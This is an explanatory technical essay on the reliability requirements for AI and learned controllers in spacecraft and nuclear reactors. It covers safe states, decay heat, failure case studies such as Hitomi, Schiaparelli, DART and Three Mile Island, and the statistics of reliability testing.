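# Robustness and Reliability Requirements for AI Controllers in Spacecraft and Nuclear Reactors

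## What the controllers do and when it is safe to stop them

A controller is the software or hardware that reads measurements from a machine and sends commands to its actuators, the parts that move or push something. In a spacecraft, the actuators are mostly spinning wheels and thrusters. In a nuclear reactor, which here means a fission reactor, they are control rods, pumps and valves. A wrong or missing command can cause irreversible damage. A satellite with its solar panels turned from the Sun drains its batteries, and a reactor core without cooling can melt. Engineers therefore require these controllers to be both reliable and robust. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time, or on a stated demand, under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions differ from what the designers assumed.

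Most spacecraft and reactor controllers follow rules written by people. Researchers have begun to replace some of these rules with neural networks, and a few of the networks have flown on spacecraft. How much a network is allowed to do depends heavily on what happens to the spacecraft or reactor when the controller stops.

### The control loop and its layers

A controller repeats four steps: measure, estimate, decide and actuate. LADEE, a NASA probe that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014, had a fairly typical control loop. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver* lists a star tracker, four rate gyros, an inertial measurement unit and twelve coarse Sun sensors for measuring the probe's attitude, which is the direction it points. Estimation software combined the readings into one estimate of the attitude. Control software compared the estimate with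 the desired attitude and commanded four reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels fixed to the frame. When the motor speeds a wheel up in one direction, the craft turns in the other. The sensors then measure the new attitude and the loop starts again.

A reactor holds its power steady in much the same way. The control rods contain materials such as boron or hafnium that absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods further into the core leaves fewer neutrons to carry on the chain reaction, and power falls. Operators of boiling water reactors can also vary the flow of water through the core, and operators of pressurised water reactors can vary the amount of boron dissolved in the cooling water, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). When the measured power is too high, the controller inserts the rods a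 little, or in a boiling water reactor reduces the flow, and then measures again.

Other loops sit above this one. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical stack for a spacecraft. A human operator states what the mission should achieve, and a planner chooses the tasks. A guidance layer turns the tasks into waypoints, a trajectory layer turns the waypoints into positions or attitudes, and a low-level controller turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. Engineers call the lowest loop the inner loop and the one above it the outer loop. A reactor has a shorter stack, in which operators set a power level and a controller moves the rods to hold it.

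The layers have different requirements. In the inner loop a late command is as bad as a wrong one, so the calculation must be short and take a predictable time. A planner at the top can often run for minutes, which leaves more room for heavy computation, and a person may be able to read the plan before anything moves. But the lower layers offer only limited protection against a poor plan, since an inner loop will follow a bad waypoint as accurately as a good one. The neural network that Hobbs and colleagues tested in orbit worked at the waypoint level, setting target attitudes that the satellite's attitude control system turned into wheel commands. The layers still interfered with each other. In ground tests, the team had to make the network issue commands less often because the satellite needed time to settle between manoeuvres.

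### Written rules and trained networks

A standard rule for the decision step is proportional-derivative control. For a satellite turning about one axis, let *e* be the angle by which it misses its target and *ω* the rate at which it is turning. The controller commands a torque

u = −K_p · e − K_d · ω

The first term pushes back in proportion to the error, like a spring, and the second opposes the motion, like a shock absorber. An engineer chooses the strength of each, K_p and K_d. For a rigid satellite with moment of inertia J and a fixed target, the error obeys J·e″ + K_d·e′ + K_p·e = 0, so it dies away for any positive K_p and K_d. Setting K_d = 2√(K_p·J) gives the quickest return that does not oscillate. This short proof holds only for an idealised satellite, because real wheels have speed limits and real sensors have delays.

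A neural network replaces those two numbers with many adjustable ones, called weights. Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Networks trained for control are small. Hobbs and colleagues give a usual range of two to six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) with 32 to 512 units each, or roughly 1,000 to 1.3 million weights between hidden layers. A controller whose mapping from measurements to commands comes from training is called a learned controller.

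Spacecraft researchers often set the network's weights by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises a numerical reward. The network issues a command in a simulator, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour commands that scored well. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands to millions of simulations. A simulator that runs this often must be simple, so it leaves out details such as sensor noise, actuator limits and some of the dynamics. Because of this difference between the simulator and the real machine, called the simulation-to-reality gap, a controller that does well in simulation may fail on the real machine.

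Once training ends, engineers normally freeze the network's weights and load it on the flight computer, where it performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions. The network then does not change in orbit, and the same observation always produces the same command. Hobbs and colleagues expect training to stay on the ground in the near term, because training on board would reduce the testing that can be done before use. A frozen network may still respond badly to an input unlike anything in its training, and it will repeat that response whenever it receives the same input.

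### Faults, failures and safe states

Engineers distinguish faults from failures. NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) defines a failure as the unacceptable performance of an intended function, and a fault as the physical or logical cause that explains it. If a gyro stops reporting because of a cracked solder joint, the gyro has failed and the cracked joint is the fault. The handbook defines failure tolerance as the ability to perform a function despite a specified number of coincident, independent causes of specified types. A spacecraft that tolerates one failure may therefore not survive two, or a single cause that affects both copies of a unit.

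JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a set of guidelines from the NASA laboratory that ran Voyager and Cassini, directs designers to assume, at a minimum, that faults occur one at a time and that no new fault occurs until the response to the last one has ended. The guidelines usually do not require on-board protection against design errors in the spacecraft's hardware and software. This leaves a gap for learned controllers. When a network gives a bad command because its training never covered the situation, no part has broken, and the error looks much more like a design error than like the hardware failures that such protection exists to catch.

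*Dependable Systems* (2025), a course lecture from NC State University, distinguishes two ways of stopping after a failure. A fail-stop system simply shuts down. A fail-safe system first moves to a condition that limits further damage, and then stops. This condition is a safe state, which the system can enter after a fault and hold without causing harm. A fail-operational system continues to perform its function after the fault. NASA's explanation of its fault recovery requirement lists both continued mission operations and safe shutdown as acceptable outcomes.

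The choice between them depends on the time to criticality, which NASA's draft handbook defines as the time a failure's effects take to spread until they irrevocably compromise an objective. People can deal with the problem if that time is long, but the response must be automatic if it is short. If the system cannot reach a safe state before the time runs out, only a fail-operational design is acceptable.

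A satellite in an ordinary phase of its mission can usually reach a safe state, which engineers call safe mode. NASA's software design principles describe this as a state in which temperature and orientation are stable, the solar panels bring in more power than the craft uses, the radio transmits and accepts commands, and the craft needs no immediate instructions to stay healthy. Under the JPL guidelines, safe mode should last about two weeks and should first protect the hardware, then preserve the ability to receive commands, and then the ability to transmit. To enter safe mode, the spacecraft abandons its stored sequence of activities and switches off everything it does not need.

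Entering safe mode can do little harm to a mission. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that the Saturn orbiter once put itself into safe mode nine days before a flyby of the moon Titan. Engineers thought Cassini was unlikely to resume full operations in time, but 53 more Titan flybys were scheduled. Such margins make orbiting satellites, and their attitude control in particular, attractive for testing learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that early experiments concentrated on attitude control, where a mistake threatens power and communication in ways that operators can manage. Safe mode has to work for this approach to be safe, because it is itself a controller with sensors and actuators, and NASA lost its Lewis spacecraft to a flawed safe mode.

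### When a spacecraft cannot stop

Some manoeuvres cannot be stopped safely partway through. Cassini could skip a flyby, but it had only one chance to enter orbit around Saturn. *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn* (Harwood, 2004) describes the probe following stored instructions to prepare for the 96-minute rocket firing this required. During such critical events, the JPL guidelines reverse their usual priorities and put completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety.

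The LADEE probe had to fire its main engine on 6 October 2013 for the Moon's gravity to capture it. Cannon and colleagues calculated that the mission would still have met most of its science objectives if the burn had started five minutes late, but only the minimum objectives if it had started fifteen minutes late. With a delay of more than twenty minutes, the mission would have failed. Safe mode would have turned the craft away from the direction needed for the burn, so the team disabled most of the automatic fault responses before the manoeuvre. A tripped limit would then only raise a message on the operators' consoles.

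The team adjusted individual protections for the burn rather than switching them all off. Normally the control system would abort a burn if the attitude error passed 10 degrees. The engineers raised the limit to 180 degrees, the largest error possible, which disabled the check. A stalled attitude estimator was normally just logged, but they set it to restart the processor, because a burn in an unknown direction would be useless. A restart normally ended in safe mode, but they rewrote the sequence so that, for this one day, it would have turned the craft back to the burn attitude, ready for a command from the ground to fire. The burn went without incident, so no real fault tested these arrangements.

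Stopping a controller safely is even harder during a landing. The Perseverance rover entered the Martian atmosphere at about 20,000 kilometres an hour and was on the surface about seven minutes later (NASA, 2021). A lander cannot pause its descent to hold a safe attitude and wait, so a backup must be able to finish the landing. For a learned controller, this requirement is far harder to meet than the one in orbit, where the backup only has to find the Sun and keep the radio on.

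### Shutting down a reactor

Operators or automatic equipment can halt the fission in a reactor within seconds by inserting all the control rods, an action called a scram. But the radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind continue to decay and give off heat, and the control rods don't affect this decay.

Published figures for this decay heat differ slightly. The National Research Council puts it at up to about 6 per cent of the reactor's licensed power immediately after shutdown. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives roughly 7 per cent at shutdown, falling to about 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives 6 to 7 per cent initially and less than 1 per cent within a day, while the American Nuclear Society gives less than 1 per cent after only a few hours. Some variation is expected because the amount depends on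 how long the reactor ran and at what power. For a reactor that had been producing 1,000 megawatts of heat, Engineering Library's percentages equal 70 megawatts at shutdown, 20 after an hour and 10 after a day. Ten megawatts can boil away more than four kilograms of water every second.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and that heat must be removed. The National Research Council calls cooling crucial in the first few days and says that it remains necessary, at lower levels, for years. At Fukushima in 2011, the loss of cooling led to severe core damage in three reactors. A safe state therefore requires both stopping the chain reaction and cooling the core, and these functions need opposite responses to a fault. The function that stops the chain reaction can be fail-safe, inserting the control rods whenever there is doubt. The cooling function has to be fail-operational,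 meaning that it keeps working after a fault, because shutting down the pumps would make matters worse. An engineer could accept an AI technique for adjusting power on the grounds that a scram is always available, but that argument does not justify using the technique to control cooling.

### Why help from outside comes late

Operators on Earth can rescue a spacecraft only if they hear about the problem in time, reach the craft by radio and find a remedy that needs no spare parts. When Perseverance landed on Mars, its signal took more than eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the rover was already on the ground when its operators heard that it had entered the atmosphere. The Moon is much closer, but LADEE passed behind it just before its burn and was out of contact. Its team expected to have about five minutes between regaining the signal and starting the burn. Cannon and colleagues judged that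 too little for more than a limited diagnosis, so they prepared responses that one command could trigger. JPL's guidelines assign a fault response to the spacecraft only if action is necessary within two weeks of detection, or if a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, and leave all other responses to people.

At a reactor plant, people are close by, and the main difficulty is responding in time. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), warns that people have less time to respond to an AI fault as a system takes over more of their decisions. For the most consequential and autonomous uses, a person may be technically able to check the output, but not within a reasonable time. A supervisor who cannot act before a command takes effect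 adds little to the controller's reliability.

The other limit is access to the reactor, which sits in a steel pressure vessel inside a containment with reinforced concrete walls that may be a metre thick. Radiation also restricts who can go near it and for how long. An accident makes access even harder. At Fukushima, hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings and impeded emergency work on site, according to the National Academies' (2014) summary of the same study.

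### Why protection stands apart from control

A reactor has two automatic systems. The control system works continuously to hold power at the level the operators have set. The protection system, which often goes months without acting, shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a fixed limit.

A shared sensor shows why the control and protection systems should be separate. Suppose both use the same power detector, which drifts until it shows only 90 per cent of the true value. The protection system should shut the reactor down at 110 per cent of full power. When the reactor is at full power, the detector reads 90 per cent, so the control system withdraws the rods until the reading returns to 100. True power is now about 111 per cent, but the protection system also reads 100 and does nothing, so the fault that caused the emergency also hides it. With its own detector, the protection system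 would have shut the reactor down. The same reasoning applies to a shared processor, power supply or piece of software.

Another reason is that a protection system is simpler than a control system. A control system must balance many variables, and its owners will want to tune and improve it. A protection system compares readings with limits, so engineers can hope to list the ways it might fail. The three regulators favour the simplest technology that will do a job, and suggest placing simple technology alongside AI so that unknown failures of the AI cannot cause harm. They also want several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on only one.

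A control system can still cause harm even when it is separate from the protection system. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on the turbines. The turbines then trip more often, so the reactor shuts down more often and the protection system has to act more often than it should. The regulators also list AI-optimised control algorithms, as well as protection algorithms, among the possible uses in which a failure could significantly affect safety.

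Spacecraft engineers separate control from protection less sharply. LADEE's fault responses were part of its flight software, and its operators could disable them when a false alarm might do more harm than the fault itself. Reactor designers seldom face that trade-off, because stopping the chain reaction is almost always the right response to a doubtful reading. They can therefore let the protection system overrule the controller, whatever technique the controller uses.

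## How control systems have failed

Investigators have traced three failures in space and one at a nuclear power plant from a small error to the loss of a spacecraft, a mission or a reactor core. In each case a controller, or the people operating it, acted on a wrong value although other evidence on board or in the control room contradicted it. None of these systems used machine learning, but a controller that did would have to cope with the same kinds of error.

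### Hitomi: a false rotation became a real one

The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) explains how the 2.7-tonne satellite worked out its attitude. Gyros measured how fast it was turning, and software added up these rates to find the angle. Gyros read slightly high or low, an error called bias, and the adding-up makes the error grow. A gyro that is wrong by 0.01 degrees a second puts the angle wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The software therefore used a star tracker, a camera that finds the attitude from the positions of stars, to estimate the bias *b* and subtract it:

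estimated rate = gyro reading − b

A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions and measurements according to the weight given to each, kept *b* up to date.

On 26 March, at about 03:22 Japanese time, Hitomi was due to finish turning towards a new target. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. When the tracker restarted at 04:10, the software reset the filter. JAXA had tuned the filter to respond strongly after a reset so that observations could begin sooner, but this also made *b* jump briefly to a wrong value until more star readings corrected it. This time the tracker dropped out almost at once, probably because it found too few bright stars, and *b* stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour.

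The satellite was still, but the software calculated that it was turning. The controller used the reaction wheels to stop the supposed rotation, which started a real one at about the same speed. By 04:14 the star tracker was working again and measuring the attitude correctly. The software discarded its readings because JAXA had set it to ignore the tracker whenever the tracker's reading and the software's own estimate differed by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the estimate drifts that far in less than three minutes, and the tracker had been out for up to four minutes.

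Hitomi also carried Sun sensors, which could have exposed the error. In normal operation the satellite kept one side within 30 degrees of the Sun, but the sensors measured accurately over only 20 degrees, and JAXA worried that they would trigger safe mode needlessly and interrupt observations. The software therefore checked the Sun's direction using its own attitude estimate, which was wrong. JAXA had considered an automatic alarm for when a star tracker's readings went unused, but it left this monitoring to ground staff and did not communicate the procedure properly. Ground stations received data showing the wrong attitude at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and nobody intervened. By the last contact, the side that should have faced the Sun pointed about 123 degrees away from it.

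At this speed a full turn takes more than 16 hours, which would not damage a satellite. But the false attitude estimate also affected the reaction wheels, which absorb outside disturbances by spinning faster. Magnetic coils push against the Earth's magnetic field so that the wheels can slow down, but they need a correct attitude estimate to push in the right direction. At the last contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum, close to their limit of 120. JAXA's simulations indicate that they passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, and that the software then switched to a safe mode that steers with thrusters.

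The thruster settings were wrong because of a table that staff had uploaded four weeks earlier, after the satellite extended a long instrument boom. The table gave the firing time of each thruster for each direction of torque. An operator doing the task for the first time had left minus signs on some entries that should have been positive, and nobody had run the table through the simulator. In JAXA's simplified example with four thrusters, a request for 100 units of negative torque about one axis should fire thrusters 2 and 4 for 100 units of time. With the wrong signs, the table gave −100 for those two and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. A fuel-saving step then subtracted the smallest value from all four, leaving 2 and 4 at zero and 1 and 3 at 100. Thrusters 1 and 3 produce positive torque, so the command to slow the rotation made it faster.

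JAXA estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37. Its structural analysis found that the solar panels would break at a spin of around 150 degrees a second, and both probably snapped off at the base. The account of this last phase relies on simulation and telescope observations of the debris, because no telemetry covers it. JAXA gave up its recovery efforts on 28 April. The satellite was intended to work for three years but was lost less than six weeks after launch. HotHardware's *$286 Million Japanese Hitomi X-Ray Satellite Killed By Botched Software Update* gives the cost and calls the upload a software update, but JAXA says the upload changed parameters and left the software itself unchanged.

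### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Schiaparelli lander to practise landing on Mars before a larger mission planned for 2020. The lander entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016 and opened its parachute at an altitude of 12 kilometres, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The parachute's inflation made the capsule swing about 2.5 times a second. The capsule briefly turned faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure, and the unit raised a saturation flag, indicating that it had reached its maximum reading.

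The inquiry led by ESA's inspector general found that the guidance software calculated attitude as if the capsule were turning at the maximum measurable rate for as long as the flag stayed up (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017, *EXOMARS 2016*). The capsule was actually swinging back and forth, so its attitude changed far less. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and had the lander almost upside down. The swinging soon died away, and the real lander hung nearly upright under its parachute.

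The error did no harm until the radar came on at 14:46:19. A radar altimeter measures distance along its beam, and the software must correct for the beam's tilt to find the height above the ground:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a true distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of roughly −3.9 kilometres. The software compared the radar with the inertial measurements, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only a faulty radar as a cause of such a disagreement. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway, together with the false attitude.

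At 14:46:49 the lander released its parachute because its calculated altitude was below the release altitude. The thrusters started two seconds later. The software decided when to switch them off using the lander's energy, which combined its altitude and speed. The large negative altitude made the calculated energy negative, so the software shut the thrusters down after three seconds, the shortest time allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds. The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 14:47:28, at about 150 metres a second.

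The software lacked simple plausibility checks. An altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, and a radar pointing at the sky would not receive echoes from the ground. Tolker-Nielsen's board thought the onboard equipment might still have achieved a landing after the saturation if the software had included such checks and a backup mode to use when a check failed.

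Better testing could have prevented the attitude error. Engineers believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but it lasted longer, and nobody had measured it when they accepted the unit. They did not expect the sensor to saturate because their simulations left out the pulsing of a parachute's area at supersonic speed. When NASA ran a more detailed parachute model after the crash, many of the simulated descents exceeded the sensor's limit. ESA lost the lander and the chance to demonstrate the final powered descent before the 2020 mission.

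### DART: a rendezvous that ended in a collision

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft launched on 15 April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre near it without human help. (The later asteroid mission called DART is unrelated.) According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft had no means of receiving commands, which its designers considered appropriate for a test of autonomy.

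DART's software estimated its position and speed and compared them with measurements from a GPS receiver. If the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and restarted from the receiver's values. The receiver's velocity was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, enough to shift the calculated position by more than 100 metres in three minutes if left uncorrected. Each new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements until the software reset it again, about every three minutes for the whole mission. DART fired its thrusters to correct position errors that were partly imaginary, and used far more propellant than planned.

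A setting called the gain kept the cycle going. In a simple form, the correction works like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

When the gain K is small, measurements hardly change the estimate. The engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, after correcting a units error in a simulation, and under schedule pressure, they did not test the new value adequately. Investigators later found that the original, higher gain would have ended the cycle.

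The software was required to tolerate a velocity error of 2 metres a second, but it could not handle one a third that size. The pre-flight simulation did not reveal the problem because it assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, told SpaceNews that the receiver's error would not have mattered if the software had allowed for it.

The collision followed from a second weakness. Close to the target, an optical sensor was supposed to take over from GPS, measuring first direction and then distance. The software would start using the sensor's distance readings only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on, it could steer accurately towards the satellite but could not determine its distance from it.

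DART had a collision avoidance system, which activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance software and so relied on the same false distance. At the moment of collision, the navigation data showed DART 130 metres from MUBLCOM and retreating at 0.3 metres a second. It was actually approaching at 1.5 metres a second. DART had no independent distance sensor for collision avoidance, and the investigators recommended one for all future craft of this kind.

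MUBLCOM survived and returned to service. DART then retired itself because its propellant estimate was also wrong, indicating an almost empty tank when about 30 per cent was left. The mission cost 110 million dollars and met none of its 14 requirements for operations close to the target.

### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, people rather than software acted on false information. On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor lost the feedwater that carried its heat away, and it shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as intended to lower the pressure in the cooling circuit, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

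The operators at Three Mile Island thought a valve had shut because a light in the control room indicated so. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that a signal to close had been sent. No instrument on the panel directly showed the valve's position. Other readings pointed to a leak, but the operators did not act on them. Their emergency procedure for this valve also left out the fact that the leak would continue unless they closed a second valve in the same line.

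The plant's emergency injection system started automatically and began to replace the lost water. The operators then reduced the flow because of another misleading reading. They had learned to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that regulates the circuit's pressure. A high level normally means that the circuit is full. But this time the level stayed high while the circuit emptied, because the open valve was at the top of the tank and, as the pressure fell, water boiled elsewhere in the circuit and pushed more water up into the tank.

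In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant, more than a third of its supply. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated. BTW Media, a news outlet that compared the official investigations, reports that they agree on this sequence, from the stuck valve and reduced injection to severe fuel damage. The reactor never ran again. It would have suffered little harm if the operators had left the injection pumps running or closed the second valve in time.

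The automatic shutdown had worked. The damage came from decay heat, after people had overruled the system that was removing it.

### Correct software and incomplete fault lists

Schiaparelli's guidance software did what its specification required. ESA specialists who examined it for the inquiry concluded that it had performed as expected, and had even reproduced a sign error in the specification, though that error played no part in the crash. The software that crashed the lander would therefore have passed a test against its specification. Engineers also have to test the specification against conditions its writers did not expect, in this case a saturated sensor.

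The lists of faults that engineers prepared for consistently left out subtle failures. DART's analysts studied what would happen if a navigation component failed completely, but not what would happen if it kept working and gave slightly wrong data. Schiaparelli's designers planned for a faulty radar but not for an error in the lander's estimate of its orientation. Before Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small leaks like the one through the valve. Total failures are easier to imagine. They are also easier to detect, because a component that is slightly wrong can pass every test of whether it is working.

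JPL's assumption that faults occur one at a time is reasonable for parts that break at random, but it can also fail when faults lie dormant. Hitomi's thruster table had been wrong for four weeks before anything used it, so when the star tracker dropped out, the satellite already had two faults. Redundant hardware does not necessarily solve this, because a single cause can disable several units, as happened on the first Ariane 5 rocket and at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden.

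### Recovery actions that made things worse

Hitomi's safe mode and DART's resets were both meant to correct errors, but the safe mode destroyed the satellite and the resets kept feeding the wrong velocity back into DART's calculations. Fault responses tend to run rarely, with settings that nobody has used recently, and when the controller's information is least reliable.

NASA lost another spacecraft in a similar way in 2025. Lunar Trailblazer, a small probe meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February and lost contact with Earth the next day. The *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (Melito, 2025) describes a chain of false alarms and harmful responses. The overvoltage limit was too low, so the software repeatedly reacted to an overvoltage that had not happened. An engineer had worked out the correct limit before launch, but it never reached the flight software. A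 sign error in the safe mode turned the solar panels away from the Sun. Commands from safe mode and the voltage response then conflicted, and the computer restarted. The board concluded that, given enough time, the team could have recovered from any one of these problems, but not from all of them together.

A test before launch should have caught the sign error. The project had listed a complete test of the panels' pointing as mandatory but never ran it with the final software. An earlier motor test had shown the two panels rotating in opposite directions, but engineers closed the issue with a note that the software would compensate.

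These cases imply that engineers must test any backup controller with the final software and settings, starting from the bad conditions in which it will take over, and must give it at least one measurement that does not come from the system it replaces. JAXA reached a similar conclusion. If a Sun sensor with a wide enough view had triggered Hitomi's safe mode earlier, the software would have switched to the backup processor and cleared the false bias while the wheels were still usable, so the spacecraft would not have used the faulty thruster table.

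### What a learned controller might change

The investigation reports do not discuss learned controllers, so what follows is inference from the failures they describe.

The Hitomi and DART failures are weak evidence that spacecraft need machine learning. A learned controller might tolerate odd sensor data better, because engineers can train it in simulations where gyros drift, star trackers drop out and GPS velocities are wrong, and reward it for keeping the spacecraft safe. It could learn to combine all its sensors, whereas Hitomi's software rejected a working star tracker at a fixed limit of one degree. It might also avoid an abrupt rule like DART's, which withheld the distance readings because the craft had missed a sphere by less than 2 metres. But a higher gain or a larger sphere would also have worked for DART, as would a wider Sun sensor for Hitomi, and these conventional changes would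 have cost less.

The benefit also depends on simulating the right faults. DART's simulation assumed a perfect GPS receiver, and Schiaparelli's modelled the parachute's motion as too gentle. In both projects, the poor simulation hid a weakness in hand-written software. The harm would be greater for a learned controller, because it is trained in the simulator as well as tested there. Training with Schiaparelli's parachute model would have included few or no cases of a saturated sensor, and no engineer would have written a rule to handle them.

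A network that only sets target attitudes, like the one Hobbs and colleagues flew, could not have stopped Hitomi's false rotation, which arose in the control layer below. The network would have kept sending sensible targets to a controller that had the wrong estimate of where the satellite was pointing.

A learned controller looks clearly harder to inspect than a conventional one. The investigators could point to a one-degree limit, a gain, a saturation flag and a table of signs, and say what each should have been. In a neural network, the equivalent of the one-degree limit would be spread over thousands of weights, and an engineer could discover it only by trying many inputs and watching the outputs. This makes it harder to find the cause of a failure and to show that a correction has not created a new problem elsewhere.

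But written assumptions only help if people act on them. Reviewers of Hitomi's design discussed the jump in the bias estimate before launch and confirmed that it happened. They decided that the filter did not need retuning, although some of them disagreed. If the design had used a neural network instead, the reviewers might not have known about such a problem.

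## Reliability targets and the testing needed to show them

Before a safety-related controller is built, engineers normally set a target for the maximum rate at which it may fail. Showing that software meets this target is much harder than setting it, and for the strictest targets the necessary tests would take longer than recorded history.

### How engineers state a target

A controller that runs continuously can fail at any moment, so its target is a rate, usually in dangerous failures per hour. A reactor's protection system may wait months before it has to act, so its target is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add a third measure, the probability of completing a mission without a failure, which suits missions with a natural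 length, such as a Mars landing.

The target for a standby function depends on how often the plant needs it. According to Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the calculation is

allowed probability of failure on demand = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and its owner can tolerate one failed shutdown in 10,000 years. The protection system may then fail on one demand in 10,000, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. If a poor controller caused ten emergency shutdowns a year, the limit would drop to 10⁻⁵. An AI controller that causes more emergency shutdowns than the one it replaces therefore requires a more reliable protection system.

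IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts reliability targets into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table below shows the bands as listed by the equipment maker PR electronics. Another equipment maker, Pepperl+Fuchs, puts the dividing line between the table's two columns at one demand a year.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
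|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A year has almost 9,000 hours, so the hourly figures look stricter than they are. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means about one failure every 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ per hour means about one every 114,000 years.

### What reactor software may claim

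Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability that a plant's owner may claim for software. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) starts from a probability of failure on demand of about 0.3, so a computer-based system with no special justification is credited with working about seven times in ten. To claim higher reliability, the owner must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that an independent team has examined the finished product. Even then, the lowest failure probability that ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴, although it may accept a lower one if software engineering improves.

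Some reactors need much higher reliability than that. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British pressurised water reactor, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Software alone could not have provided this, since the British guideline of the early 1990s already stopped at 10⁻⁴. The government minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers would cover the more likely ones (Hansard, 1989). If the primary system achieves 10⁻⁴ and the two fail independently, the secondary system needs only 10⁻³. The computer has no such backup for the rarest faults, but the formula above allows a higher chance of failure when demands are rare.

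Targets have since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of the EPR, a newer reactor design, had a target of 10⁻⁹ in the version proposed for Britain. If one computer-based system achieved 10⁻⁴, the rest of the protection system would have to contribute a further factor of 10⁻⁵.

Ordinary control systems have looser limits because a protection system backs them up. In ONR's lowest safety class, an owner may initially claim one dangerous failure in ten years, or one in a hundred years with stronger evidence. A learned controller would have its easiest target in this class.

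### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose *n* so that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻⁴, this comes to 29,956 tests. If the system passes them all, the testers have 95 per cent confidence that its probability of failure is below 10⁻⁴. The number of tests is close to 3/p, so a limit of 10⁻³ takes 2,995 tests and a limit of 10⁻² takes 299.

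ONR asks for higher confidence when statistical tests support a safety claim than when they provide best estimates for a plant-wide risk analysis. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests. For best estimates, 50 per cent confidence may be enough, which takes about 7,000 tests. These figures assume that no test fails. If one does, engineers have to correct the system and test the new version.

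Testing on this scale is practical for simple devices. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes tests at EDF Energy, which operates nuclear power stations in Britain. One campaign, on relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, showed a probability of failure below 10⁻². It cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of covid restrictions. In another, engineers ran more than 3,000 tests, each about a minute long, on a detector that raises an alarm when strain changes too quickly. That many tests without a failure support an upper limit of about 10⁻³ on the probability of failure, at 95 per cent confidence. At the same pace, 46,000 tests on one rig would take about 32 days of continuous testing.

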